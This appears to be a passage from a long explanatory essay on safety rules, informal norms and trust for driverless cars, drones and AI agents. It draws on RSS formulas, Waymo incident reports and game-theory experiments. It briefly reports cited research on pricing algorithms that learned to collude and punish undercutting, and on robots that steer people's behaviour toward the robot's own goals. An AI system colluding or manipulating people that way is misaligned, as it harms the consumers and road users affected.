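The best-known attempt for cars is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* while at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology. RSS starts from the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others, and turns five common-sense rules into formulas. A car must not hit another from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. It must be careful where it cannot see far, and must avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another.

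The rule about hitting a car from behind has the simplest formula. The worst case is that the front car suddenly brakes hard while the rear car is still accelerating. The rear car needs a moment to respond and then brakes less sharply than the car ahead. To avoid a collision even then, it needs a gap of at least:

d = v·t + ½·a·t² + (v + a·t)² ÷ (2b) − u² ÷ (2B)

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
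| d | minimum gap between the cars | |
| v | speed of the rear car | 25 m/s (90 km/h) |
| u | speed of the front car | 25 m/s |
| t | response time of the rear car | 0.5 s |
| a | most the rear car accelerates during the response time | 3 m/s² |
| b | least the rear car brakes afterwards | 4 m/s² |
| B | most the front car brakes | 8 m/s² |

If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero. In the example, the rear car covers about 13 metres during its response time and reaches 26.5 m/s. It needs another 88 metres to stop, which makes 101 metres in all. The front car stops within 39 metres, so the minimum gap is about 62 metres.

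Now suppose that the front car brakes at no more than 6 m/s². It needs 52 metres to stop, and the minimum gap falls by 13 metres to about 49 metres. The rear car is unchanged, so the reduction comes entirely from an assumption about how hard the front car will brake. If the rear car keeps a 49-metre gap and the front car brakes at 8 m/s², the rear car could hit it at about 37 km/h. The rear car would avoid the collision only by braking harder than the rate used in the formula.

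Engineers could cautiously assume that the car in front can stop instantly, but a car following at 90 km/h would then need a gap of 101 metres, and traffic could not flow normally. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set values such as the maximum braking rate, because these determine what every driver, human or robotic, may assume about the others.

RSS also specifies what a car must do when the gap becomes too small. It may carry on for the response time, without accelerating by more than a, and must then brake by at least b until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. A car that follows this procedure provably never hits the car in front, because it starts at a safe distance, and whenever the distance becomes unsafe, the procedure leads back to a safe distance or to a standstill without a collision. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study in formal verification,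 states such safety theorems for cars driving in the same direction and for cars driving towards each other.

A proof of safety is attractive because demonstrating safety by driving takes so long. By the paper's estimate, the risk of a fatal accident is about one per million hours of human driving. At 30 miles per hour, a company would need some 30 million miles to begin to show that its cars match this. Even a system exactly as dangerous as a human driver has a 37% chance of completing that distance without a fatal accident. Showing that the cars are a thousand times safer would take 30 billion miles, and in principle the company would have to start counting again whenever it changed the software. In October 2025, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) noted that Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles and was adding about two million a week. At that pace, 30 billion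 miles would take nearly 300 years.

But the proof holds only if the car detects the others correctly and they stay within the limits the engineers chose for them.

### Agreeing on what others might do

The engineers' association IEEE has since written a standard about these assumptions. IEEE 2846 lists what a safety model must assume about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users in common driving situations. According to IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022), the assumptions cover how pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles move. They are meant to keep a car safe without restricting it more than necessary.

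The standard specifies which assumptions a company has to make, but not their values. Two companies can both comply even if one assumes that the car in front brakes at 6 m/s² and the other assumes 8 m/s². A companion document, IEEE (2024), describes ways to find suitable values, update them as a situation develops and check the choice against the model's output. The working group's page, IEEE's *VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety*, warns that following this practice does not guarantee the safety of the overall system.

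Even without values, a list is useful to anyone who has to judge a car's behaviour. After a rear-end collision, for example, an investigator can ask what braking the company assumed and why. The list is less useful to other drivers, who still cannot tell how much room a particular fleet will leave.

### "Well clear" in feet and seconds

US air traffic rules require pilots to pass well clear of other aircraft but do not define the term. Pilots judge it by looking out of the window. Drones carry no pilot, so the systems that keep them away from other aircraft need a measurable limit. A US standards committee settled on a definition for larger drones, under which a drone is no longer well clear if all three of these conditions hold:

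- modified tau is between 0 and 35 seconds
- the projected horizontal miss distance is at most 4,000 feet
- the height difference is at most 450 feet

Modified tau is TCAS's measure of remaining time, calculated here with a safety distance D of 4,000 feet (about 1,220 metres). The projected miss distance is how close the aircraft would pass horizontally if both held their course and speed. Suppose a drone and an aeroplane at the same height approach each other head-on at a combined speed of 150 metres per second. They stop being well clear when they are 5.5 kilometres apart. If the aeroplane were on course to pass 5,000 feet to the side, they would remain well clear throughout.

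The committee could base these limits on simulations as well as intuition, because researchers had simulated encounters and calculated how the risk of collision changes with the boundary. But a single definition did not suit every setting. Aircraft circling to land can pass within 4,000 feet of each other, so the definition would cause needless alarms near airports, as long time limits would for TCAS.

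A drone has to detect aircraft without a working transponder using its own sensors, which may have a short range. *Defining Well Clear Separation for Unmanned Aircraft Systems Operating with Non-Cooperative Aircraft* compared four candidate definitions of "well clear" for this case in a large number of representative encounters. All four were about equally safe, but the one without a time limit produced the most suitable alerts. For small drones, *Safe separation defined*, from the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), reports a working definition of 2,000 feet horizontally and 250 feet vertically.

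A pilot makes these adjustments without thinking of them as different rules, but engineers have to write down each rule for a drone and decide when it applies.

### A model of the competent and careful driver

UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, was the first international regulation for approving automated driving systems. It originally covered cars that keep their lane in motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h. It sets the minimum following distance as the car's speed multiplied by a time gap, which rises from 1 second at 7.2 km/h to 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h (text on Lexploria). The table below compares these distances with those from the RSS formula, using the values from the earlier example.

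| Speed | Regulation 157 | RSS, front car brakes at 6 m/s² | RSS, front car brakes at 8 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 6.7 m | 6.8 m | 7.4 m |
| 40 km/h | 15.6 m | 15.5 m | 18.1 m |
| 60 km/h | 26.7 m | 26.8 m | 32.6 m |

The regulation's distances are almost the same as those for a front car that brakes at 6 m/s². Other combinations of values would give similar distances, so the drafters may have had different values in mind. Still, the match shows that a table of distances can depend on assumptions about other drivers just as much as a formula does.

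For dangers that the table does not cover, the regulation requires a car to do at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. To make this testable, it describes such a driver in numbers. When another car cuts in, the model driver notices once that car's centre is more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to assess the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Braking then reaches 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s², within 0.6 seconds.

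*Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, from the European Commission's research centre, explains that the regulation uses driver models to separate preventable situations from unpreventable ones. For example, if a car is travelling at 60 km/h and another cuts in at 40 km/h, the model driver gets about 10 metres closer before the speeds match. If the gap was 12 metres when the driver noticed, a competent driver could have prevented a crash, so the automated car has to prevent it too. If the gap was 8 metres, the model driver would have crashed, so the crash counts as unpreventable.

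The regulation now contains another model, in which the driver eases off earlier, as soon as a gap begins to look risky. When researchers applied both models to near-crashes recorded in ordinary traffic, neither performed like the competent and careful drivers it was meant to represent. This is a serious weakness, because if the model driver is worse than a good human driver, a car can pass the test and still crash where a good driver would not.

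UN experts have since considered a looser approach for a broader regulation on automated driving. A proposed clarification in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats the competent and careful driver as a general concept. Manufacturers would explain how they determine and apply it, and no method would count as better than the others. That makes sense for city streets, where three types of motorway event cover very little of what a car encounters. But two manufacturers may then measure their cars against different ideas of a competent and careful driver.

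### Two sensible rules at a stopped school bus

Safe distances and reaction times describe how road users move. A driver also has to recognise which rule applies, and exact wording does not always help a driver do so. US traffic law, for example, clearly requires drivers to stop for a stopped school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and to stay stopped. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's taxis repeatedly stopped for such buses and then drove past them.

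Waymo explained the cause to the regulator in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software also had features to keep the cars out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The software could treat a taxi waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and move the taxi on to clear the way. Moving on is appropriate for most buses, but it is illegal and dangerous when children may be crossing.

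On 20 August 2025, Waymo released a software version with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do, and the software began to classify the cars as obstructing school buses. The features behind this were unchanged from earlier versions, where they had not had this effect. A rule can therefore produce new behaviour when engineers change the predictions that feed into it, and a test of the rule alone would miss this.

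Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had described a similar conflict. Each RSS rule limits how much a car may accelerate, so the car can obey all of them by following the strictest. If engineers added a rule that a car must speed up when another approaches fast from behind, it might have to accelerate and brake at once. In Waymo's case, one reason favoured staying and another favoured going. Following the strictest limit can't resolve that conflict, so someone has to decide which reason takes priority.

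Waymo did so in an update that it installed in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 police citations linked to the fault and no collisions. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 incidents by then and had asked Waymo to stop driving during school pick-up and drop-off times. NHTSA emailed the company to ask whether it would (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). In one of these incidents, a taxi drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

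The update did not end the violations. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo taxi in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up students. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the car sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The car had stopped correctly, but the assistant mistakenly answered "No", which led it to drive past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

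In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the update had been adequate, since most of the known violations came after it. The update may still have helped, because the fault had been widespread for only about two months beforehand, while later violations could accumulate over almost a year. A fair comparison would use the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus. But the Austin case already shows that conflicting rules were not the only cause.

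### Dead traffic lights and too many questions

On 20 December 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars had a rule to treat a junction with dark signals as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But in some cases a car also requested confirmation from a remote worker that it could go, and waited for the reply.

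In a filing to California's utilities commission, Waymo (2026) says that these requests rose far above the usual level at about 5 p.m. Replies took longer, and some cars waited at dark junctions. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area, and the fleet logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo notes that some stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic.

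*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account of the evening. The agency identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six the previous Saturday. Firefighters had to move a taxi at the substation where the power failure began, and a disabled taxi delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers spent more than two and a half hours on calls to Waymo's hotline, mostly on hold. The agency admits that it cannot cleanly separate the effect of the taxis from that of the power failure using its records, but the reports of the blocked ambulance and fire crews are specific enough to take seriously.

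The rule that a car should ask a person when in doubt is cautious, but it works badly when hundreds of cars are in doubt for the same reason. Suppose remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute and 25 arrive each minute. After 20 minutes, 100 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait five minutes. Human drivers at a failed traffic light may misjudge whose turn it is, but they do not all need permission from the same office to move.

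Some of the waiting robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first, according to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. That is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat each car as independent. A company that tests its rules on one car at a time can miss both problems.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in such requests and a way to tell its cars that an area has lost power, so that they ask less often. The company saw no safety issue in the event that the commission needed to address, but the city wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet. The city has the better argument. Waymo's changes deal with power failures, but an earthquake or a failed phone network could also leave a whole fleet uncertain.

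### Emergency scenes

The scene of a fire or a shooting has no standard layout. Hoses may lie across the road, police cars may face the wrong way, and an officer may want a driver to reverse or cross a solid line. Human drivers work out what the responders need and do it, even if it would normally be illegal. Driverless cars have often failed at this. In July 2026, NHTSA told developers that it had found "a clear pattern" of the cars interfering with first responders, including by driving into active emergency scenes and blocking ambulances.

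Axios' *Feds to Waymo no more excuses* (2026) reports that a Waymo taxi blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin while picking up a passenger nearby. Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". The size of the fleets supports his view. Someone who drives 13,000 miles a year would take more than 70 years to encounter a situation that occurs once in a million miles, while a fleet that drives two million miles a week encounters it about twice a week.

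San Francisco's firefighters have had to develop a routine for moving driverless cars. They first try hand signals. If those fail, they speak to the company through the car's external speaker and microphone. If its staff cannot move the car remotely, the firefighters may take control of it themselves. Each step takes someone away from the emergency. A car that cannot interpret a scene would do less harm if responders could move it quickly, and engineers can specify and test a way to do this more easily than they can an ability to understand every gesture.

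Companies can also keep cars away from conditions they handle badly. In another 2026 recall, NHTSA describes software that could let a Waymo car enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on a remedy. In May, the company had reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on faster roads its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane. Such restrictions work for freeways, which a car can avoid, but less well for emergencies, which can begin on any street a car is already on.

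### How much to write down

Exact rules have advantages where the danger depends on distance and speed. Engineers can test a car against them and, in some cases, prove that it will comply. Other people can dispute the numbers in the rules, and a regulator can change them. Someone driving behind a car that follows the rules also benefits without knowing the formula, because the car behaves the same way each time.

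Defenders of judgement can reply that good driving includes imposing on others a little. A car that changes lanes only when nobody has to slow down will wait a long time in dense traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject such a rule as too cautious for most societies, and their formulas allow a car to make others adjust within limits. Courtesy is harder to express in a formula, because when to let someone in depends on local custom and on what the other driver seems to expect.

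Drivers also sometimes have good reason to break a rule, for example by crossing a solid line to get around a fallen tree. Engineers can write exceptions for such cases, much as aviation rules let pilots disregard TCAS if following it would endanger the aircraft. But pilots decide for themselves when that exception applies, whereas an automated car needs software that recognises the situation. Each added exception may conflict with an existing rule, and fifty rules already form 1,225 pairs that could conflict.

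Leaving the hard cases to people only partly solves the problem. The remote assistant in Austin gave the wrong answer about the bus, and the staff on duty during the power failure could not answer quickly enough.

Exact rules and judgement can also work together within one car. RSS does not prescribe how a car chooses its manoeuvres, so a company can let a learned system drive and use the formulas to stop it from following too closely. This works well for preventing collisions, where the safe response is usually to brake. It would not have helped the ambulance in San Francisco, which needed the taxi to move.

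## How informal norms form and break down between people and machines

Written rules leave road users to settle many encounters themselves. Where parked cars narrow a street to one lane, drivers coming from opposite directions must work out who will wait. They usually manage with a wave or a flash of the headlights, and some places develop local customs. In Pittsburgh, when a light turns green, drivers going straight often let the first oncoming car turn left before they set off, although the law gives them priority. Machines that join the traffic may or may not follow such customs, and can also take away people's reasons for keeping them up.

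### Why taking turns can work

In 1969, the philosopher David Lewis explained how a convention can hold without anyone enforcing it. He treated conventions as solutions to recurring coordination problems, an idea that *Lexical Consensus* (2026) applies to artificial agents learning words. People follow a convention because they expect others to, and they prefer to follow it as long as others do, even though a different convention would also have worked. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) gives the textbook example of which side of the road to drive on, where each country's choice depended on historical precedent. Once everyone else drives on the right, a driver needs no threat of punishment to do the same.

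Giving way is harder, because it costs the driver something. Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023), in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, analyse it as a game of chicken on a single-lane road. Suppose that driving straight through is worth 10 points, and that leaving the road to let the other car pass costs 4. Your points then depend on what both of you do:

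| | Other driver goes straight | Other driver gives way |
|---|---|---|
| **You go straight** | 0 (crash) | 10 |
| **You give way** | 6 | 6 |

In a single encounter, a driver should give way if they expect the other to go straight, since 6 points are better than a crash, and go straight if they expect the other to give way. But neither knows what the other will do. If both choose at random, with odds that neither would gain by changing alone, each goes straight 40% of the time. They then crash in 16% of encounters and average 6 points, no more than if they always gave way.

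Drivers who meet repeatedly can do better by taking turns. Each gets 10 points one time and 6 the next, an average of 8, and nobody crashes. Once both expect to take turns, the arrangement sustains itself, because the driver whose turn it is to wait expects the other to go straight and so does best by waiting. Starting is hard because one driver has to give way first without knowing whether the other will do the same next time.

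Automatic steering changes the game by removing the head-on crash. If both drivers go straight, both cars swerve at the last moment. Suppose each driver loses 3 points for this and so gets 7 instead of 0. Going straight is now the better choice whatever the other driver does, since it earns 7 points instead of 6 if the other goes straight, and 10 instead of 6 if the other gives way. Yet both would do better by taking turns, which earns each an average of 8. Shirado and colleagues describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by not cooperating, although both would be better off if they cooperated.

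That description fits only if the automatic swerve takes away more than half as many points as giving way by hand. If it took away 1 point, two drivers who always went straight would get 9 points each, and they would score less by taking turns.

### Turn-taking between remote-controlled cars

Shirado and colleagues tested these predictions with 300 people in 150 pairs. Each participant drove a robot car about 6.5 cm long through a model landscape from home, watching through the car's camera. The two cars started at opposite ends of one road, and a car that left the road lost three quarters of its speed. In each of ten rounds, the bonus started at US$1.50 and shrank with time. A driver who crashed or needed more than 30 seconds got nothing for that round.

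The main experiment involved 240 of the participants. Some pairs steered and braked entirely by hand. Others had cars that braked automatically once when they came close to an obstacle, swerved automatically, or did both. Half the pairs could also send two messages, "Go ahead" and "Thank you", which the other driver saw only when facing the sender's car. The table gives the share of rounds in which drivers were taking turns.

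| | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Manual driving | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic braking and steering | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Automatic braking made drivers more considerate. In rounds without messages, it raised the share in which one driver gave way to the other from 34.6% to 48.6%. The cars approached each other more slowly, so drivers had time to see that the other was yielding and to use the gap. Crashes happened in 10.7% of manual rounds without messages, and automatic braking did not significantly reduce them. A driver still had to steer around the other car after stopping.

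Automatic steering reduced crashes, although a few drivers still hit the other car from the side when they returned to the road. But one driver gave way to the other in only 4.7% of rounds. People drove faster and left the swerving to the car. They also sent fewer messages, with at least one sent 15.3% of the time, compared with 42.3% for manual drivers. Often the cars had passed each other before a message could arrive.

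Drivers with automatic steering earned more than those in any other condition, including pairs who took turns. With messages available, they averaged 65 cents a round, while manual drivers averaged 56. The automatic swerve evidently cost so little that taking turns no longer earned drivers more, so they faced no dilemma if only earnings mattered. But they lost something that earnings didn't measure, because participants were more satisfied with a partner who had given way to them, however much they had earned.

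The results for cars that both braked and steered automatically are more troubling. The researchers made the automatic manoeuvre cost more than giving way by hand, so taking turns would have paid best, but drivers rarely did so, even with messages. Shirado and colleagues suggest that once a machine prevents the crash, people stop seeing the encounter as a problem they share. That is plausible, but each condition had only 15 pairs, so a single pair that took turns throughout would have raised the rate of turn-taking by almost seven percentage points.

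The other 60 participants switched systems halfway through. Pairs who gained automatic steering after the fifth round soon gave way less often. Pairs who lost it did not start giving way significantly more often. This suggests that a norm can disappear faster than it returns. But five rounds is a short time to build turn-taking from nothing, and with 15 pairs the experiment could easily have missed a slow recovery.

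In *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism*, Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with 240 people, half of whom drove virtual cars instead of physical ones. Again, no pair with automatic steering took turns, whether the cars were physical or virtual and whether or not the drivers could send messages. One of these drivers "wasn't really concerned about the other driver", by their own account. A manual driver made the opposite choice and explained, "I am courteous in real life."

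The effect of messages was less general. Among manual drivers of physical cars, turn-taking rose from 4.7% of rounds without messages to 24.7% with them, but in the virtual world it rose only from 15.3% to 17.3%. With messages available, virtual drivers also crashed about twice as often as drivers of physical cars, in 22.7% of rounds against 10.7%. Two short messages apparently help most when people feel they are dealing with a real car and a real person, which is somewhat encouraging for designers who want driverless cars to signal their intentions on the street.

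### Coordinating with a stranger

A pedestrian and a driver usually meet only once, so neither can repay a favour later. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, recorded 3,456 such encounters on screen between 96 people, who used two keys to adjust the speed of a pedestrian or a car. Each player started with 50 points, lost some with every change of speed and won 50 for crossing first. A collision left the driver with minus 100 points and the pedestrian with minus 150. The researchers kept changing the pairs and kept players anonymous so that no one could develop an arrangement with a particular partner.

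By comparing good encounters with bad ones, they arrived at three principles. The first is outcome predictability. In a good encounter, it becomes clear early who will cross first. The researchers trained a neural network to estimate the probability of each outcome from the players' positions and speeds, and measured the remaining uncertainty as entropy:

entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

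Suppose either the pedestrian or the car will go first. If each has a probability of 50%, the entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two outcomes. If the pedestrian slows down and the car's probability of going first rises to 90%, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits. At 99% it is 0.08 bits. Yang's version adds collision as a third outcome, which raises the maximum to 1.58 bits. The entropy fell quickly in smooth encounters but stayed high until late in those that ended in a collision.

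The second principle, value alignment, is that the players' attitudes to each other should be complementary. Yang and colleagues expressed each player's attitude as an angle, from 0° for complete selfishness to 90° for complete altruism. In good encounters the two angles soon added up to about 90°, because one player claimed priority and the other yielded. The sum was lower when both pushed ahead and higher when both held back.

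The third is advantage awareness. The player who started closer or faster usually went first, and the other accepted this. When neither had this advantage, the car was more likely to go first, probably because a collision was worse for the pedestrian.

Part of the link between predictability and success comes from the scoring. Players lost points for changing speed, so encounters in which one player yielded early and smoothly scored well, and these encounters are also easy to predict. The entropy also measures what a network trained on thousands of encounters could predict, which may be more than the players could. Still, the principles fit real crossings, where a pedestrian needs an early and unmistakable sign of who is going first.

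Language models did better when their instructions included the three principles. The researchers put five fast models in control of one player for two seconds at a time, against recordings of human opponents. Given only a description of the task, three models raised the estimated risk of collision without getting across first more often, a fourth got across first more often but at greater risk, and the fifth was safe but too hesitant. With the principles added, three models had a lower collision risk than people did and still got across first about as often.

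Language models respond too slowly to play live, so the researchers trained small, fast programs to copy one model's decisions. In live games with people, the program that followed the three principles scored nearly four times as much in total as the version without them, partly because that basic version played so badly. It also scored 43% more than two people playing each other. Another version, whose instructions simply put avoiding collisions ahead of crossing first, came within 12% of the best version's score, so it must also have beaten the human pairs, by roughly 28%. Plain caution was therefore enough to produce most of the improvement, and the principles added the ability to be safe without always waiting.

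Programs that learned only by imitating human players did worse, including one trained solely on the best encounters, which probably contained no examples of people recovering from a bad start. Advantage awareness mattered most when a program played against a copy of itself, because identical players need some difference to decide who goes first. TCAS solves the same problem by comparing transponder addresses.

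### Taking advantage of a cautious machine

People may not treat a driverless car as they would a human driver. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) tested two explanations for why people cooperate less with machines in *Algorithm exploitation*. People might doubt that a machine will cooperate, or they might take advantage of a machine they expect to cooperate. In nine experiments with five economic games, participants played for small sums against either an anonymous person or an AI agent.

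Experiments with simple games suggest that people are more willing to exploit a cooperative AI agent than a cooperative person. In one game, played for points worth money, the first player could let the second choose between 70 points each and taking 100 while the first got nothing. As second player, 75% of people shared with a human but only 34% shared with an AI agent, although they had been just as likely to expect the AI agent to cooperate. In the game of chicken, 69% cooperated with a person and 56% with an AI agent. The difference nearly disappeared in a game where betraying a cooperative partner brought no profit, so people were not simply trying to beat the machine. In another game, people reported less guilt after exploiting a kind AI agent than after exploiting a kind person.

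Chicken is the game most like traffic, but its result is one of the less secure. When Karpus and colleagues repeated the experiment with different descriptions of the AI agent, more people cooperated, partly because exploitation had weakened. They did not find this in the sharing game, which may be the better comparison for some encounters on the road. A driver who sees that a driverless car has already stopped does not have to guess what it will do, and can decide whether to let it in or drive on.

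*Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a review, concludes that AI does not consistently erode or strengthen cooperation, and that much depends on the structure of the interaction and the institutions around it. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut found in *Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation* (2026) that cooperation in groups of people and AI agents depended on how the members behaved, not on whether they were human. In *Large Language Models Overcome the Machine Penalty When Acting Fairly* (2024), language models that acted fairly in a one-off prisoner's dilemma won as much cooperation as people did, but selfish and altruistic models did not. If this carries over to the road, a car that always gives way may earn less courtesy than one that gives way only when it is the other driver's turn.

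Many driverless cars tend to give way. Lorente, Oueslati and Staes-Polet (2026), in *Relational Archetypes*, explain that designers made them defensive because the cars cannot fully account for the complexity of their surroundings. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, warn that people may start driving aggressively around a car that always yields.

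An assertive car's effect on people can wear off. *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2022) tested a simulated car with 45 people online and 10 in person. The car planned its moves as if the human driver would always respond in the way that maximized the driver's own score. People yielded at first, as the car's software predicted, but over repeated encounters they learned to ignore or avoid the car.

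However, the researchers had rewarded this car for holding the human driver back as well as for avoiding collisions. People therefore had good reason to stop yielding to it, and might have kept yielding to a car whose only goal was to merge. More broadly, the study implies that software that assumes a fixed human response will be wrong once people have learned how it behaves.

Sagheb and colleagues built a method that estimates how each of a robot's actions will change a person's later behaviour. In tests with 11 people and a drone, and with 20 people driving a simulated car, the method kept its influence better than earlier methods over more than 25 encounters. That influence need not benefit the people, because the researchers define it as changing people's behaviour in a way that helps the robot's own task. A car could do that by successfully pushing in front of other drivers every morning.

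People's behaviour may also depend on whether they know that a machine is involved. Petrova (2026), in *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games*, reports experiments in which people were less fair and cooperative when they knew that an AI system was deciding for their partner. When they were unsure, they behaved normally. Hiding that a car is driverless might therefore make people more courteous towards it, but pedestrians would then look for eye contact with a driver who is not there.

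### From small bonuses to real streets

None of these experiments put anyone in danger. A crash between the model cars cost each driver at most US$1.50, and participants in Yang's on-screen experiment lost points for a collision, which affected a modest payment. Someone who steps in front of a real driverless car because it "always stops" could die if its sensors fail. Higher stakes could make people more careful, so the experiments may overstate how readily people would exploit a driverless car. Drivers who cut in front of one risk less than pedestrians do, and may well behave more like the participants.

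The design of an economic game also determines what matters to the players. On the street, people care about being late, what their passengers think and whether the driver behind them may honk. An AI agent in a game has no use for its winnings, but a driverless taxi often carries a passenger who loses time when it is delayed. People who would happily take points from a program might hesitate to hold up a person they can see in the back seat.

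The automatic steering in the model cars was also simpler than any real system, and both drivers knew that both cars had it. Real drivers often can't tell what an oncoming car can do, and a driver who has seen the technology fail once may go back to swerving early. Shirado and colleagues note that errors could make people rely less on the machine, and that traffic with many strangers may produce different norms from ten rounds with one partner.

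A commuter may meet a different human driver every day, but every car in a fleet runs much the same software. For the commuter, meeting a hundred of the company's cars is much like meeting the same driver a hundred times. People can quickly learn how the cars behave and tell others. Only the people adapt, unless the software is also built to learn from these encounters.

Researchers could measure whether drivers exploit driverless cars by counting how often drivers cut in front of driverless and human-driven cars at the same junctions, and repeating the count as the driverless fleet grows. If exploitation is a real problem, the gap between the two rates should widen as local drivers gain experience. Researchers would also need to study encounters between two human drivers, since the model-car experiments suggest that the largest effect of automation may be on how people treat each other.

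### Conventions among AI agents

Machines can also form conventions without any people taking part. Anagnou and Salge describe an experiment by Ashery and colleagues in which 24 language-model agents played a naming game. In each round, two agents met at random and each picked a name from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent could see only its own last five encounters and was not told that it belonged to a group. The agents nevertheless settled on a shared name.

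Language models can form shared conventions quickly. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), the models that reached agreement in a naming game did so between 2 and 28 times faster than the classical computer simulation of the game. A committed minority can also overturn such a convention. In one run, six agents committed to a different name, a quarter of the population, replaced the established name within 162 encounters. This single run was chosen as an illustration, so it does not show how large a minority is usually needed.

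Agreement alone does not make a norm. Anagnou and Salge propose three tests that do not depend on what goes on inside the agents:

- The agents' behaviour becomes more alike.
- The pattern depends, or once depended, on the agents' ability to reward or punish each other.
- Repeated runs under similar conditions can end in different patterns.

Animals that all drink at the only waterhole fail the second test, because the landscape explains their behaviour. Trading firms that race to build faster connections fail the third, because competition always pushes them towards the highest speed available. The naming game passes all three, but passes the third only weakly, because some names win more often than others.

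Norms among machines can harm everyone else. Anagnou and Salge cite a simulated market in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish undercutting with a temporary price war. The exact prices varied from run to run, which meets the third test.

Whether a convention passes that test can depend on how many agents there are. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) had groups of language model agents choose between two words. They simulated the larger groups using each model's measured probability of picking either word after every possible recent history. Small groups could settle on either word. As groups of GPT-4o agents grew, the share of runs that ended in the same word rose from 63% to 100% for one pair of words. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged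 from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

Groups did not always settle on the word that single agents preferred. Llama agents tested alone favoured one word of a pair, but groups of six or more tended to settle on the other. A developer who finds little or no bias in one agent therefore cannot assume the same of a thousand copies.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that such experiments cannot distinguish a new convention from something the models learned in training. The naming game is well known, and a model trained on descriptions of it may reproduce the expected outcome. This is a strong objection to the claim that agreement emerged spontaneously, but it explains less well why the winning word changes with group size. Unexpected group behaviour remains a practical problem either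 way.

Agents find it harder to agree when their interests conflict. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, describes a repeated game in which two players want to choose the same option but prefer different ones. People typically take turns. GPT-4, now an old model, chose its own preferred option in every round, but coordinated better when prompted to predict the other player's move first. The same kind of prompt helped little in the faster encounters between pedestrians and cars that Yang studied.

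More recent models still have trouble with such games. In *GT-HarmBench* (2026), pairs of models that could not communicate chose the same option in only 47% of cases. They did better in chicken, where both cooperated 77% of the time and so avoided the worst outcome. Similarly, *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) mentions a study in which driving agents based on language models developed norms and became cautious when a collision threatened. But when two cars meet on a narrow road and both give way, one still has to go first.

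## How trust in automation is built, measured and lost

Rules and customs don't cover every situation, so people must sometimes decide how far to rely on a machine they cannot check. A passenger in a driverless taxi depends on the car, the company that runs it and the authorities that allowed it on the road. Evidence that one of these deserves trust may give little reason to trust the others.

### Trust in people, machines and institutions

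Luhmann separated trust in persons from trust in systems. People learn to trust someone by seeing how that person behaves over time, but hardly anyone can check money or air traffic control this way. They accept a banknote because they assume others will accept it too and experts are overseeing the currency. The British sociologist Anthony Giddens drew a similar distinction in *The Consequences of Modernity* (1990). He added that people form their view of a large system at "access points", where they meet someone who represents it. A driverless taxi has no such person on board, unlike an airliner, where Giddens thought a relaxed crew probably reassures passengers as much as accident statistics do.

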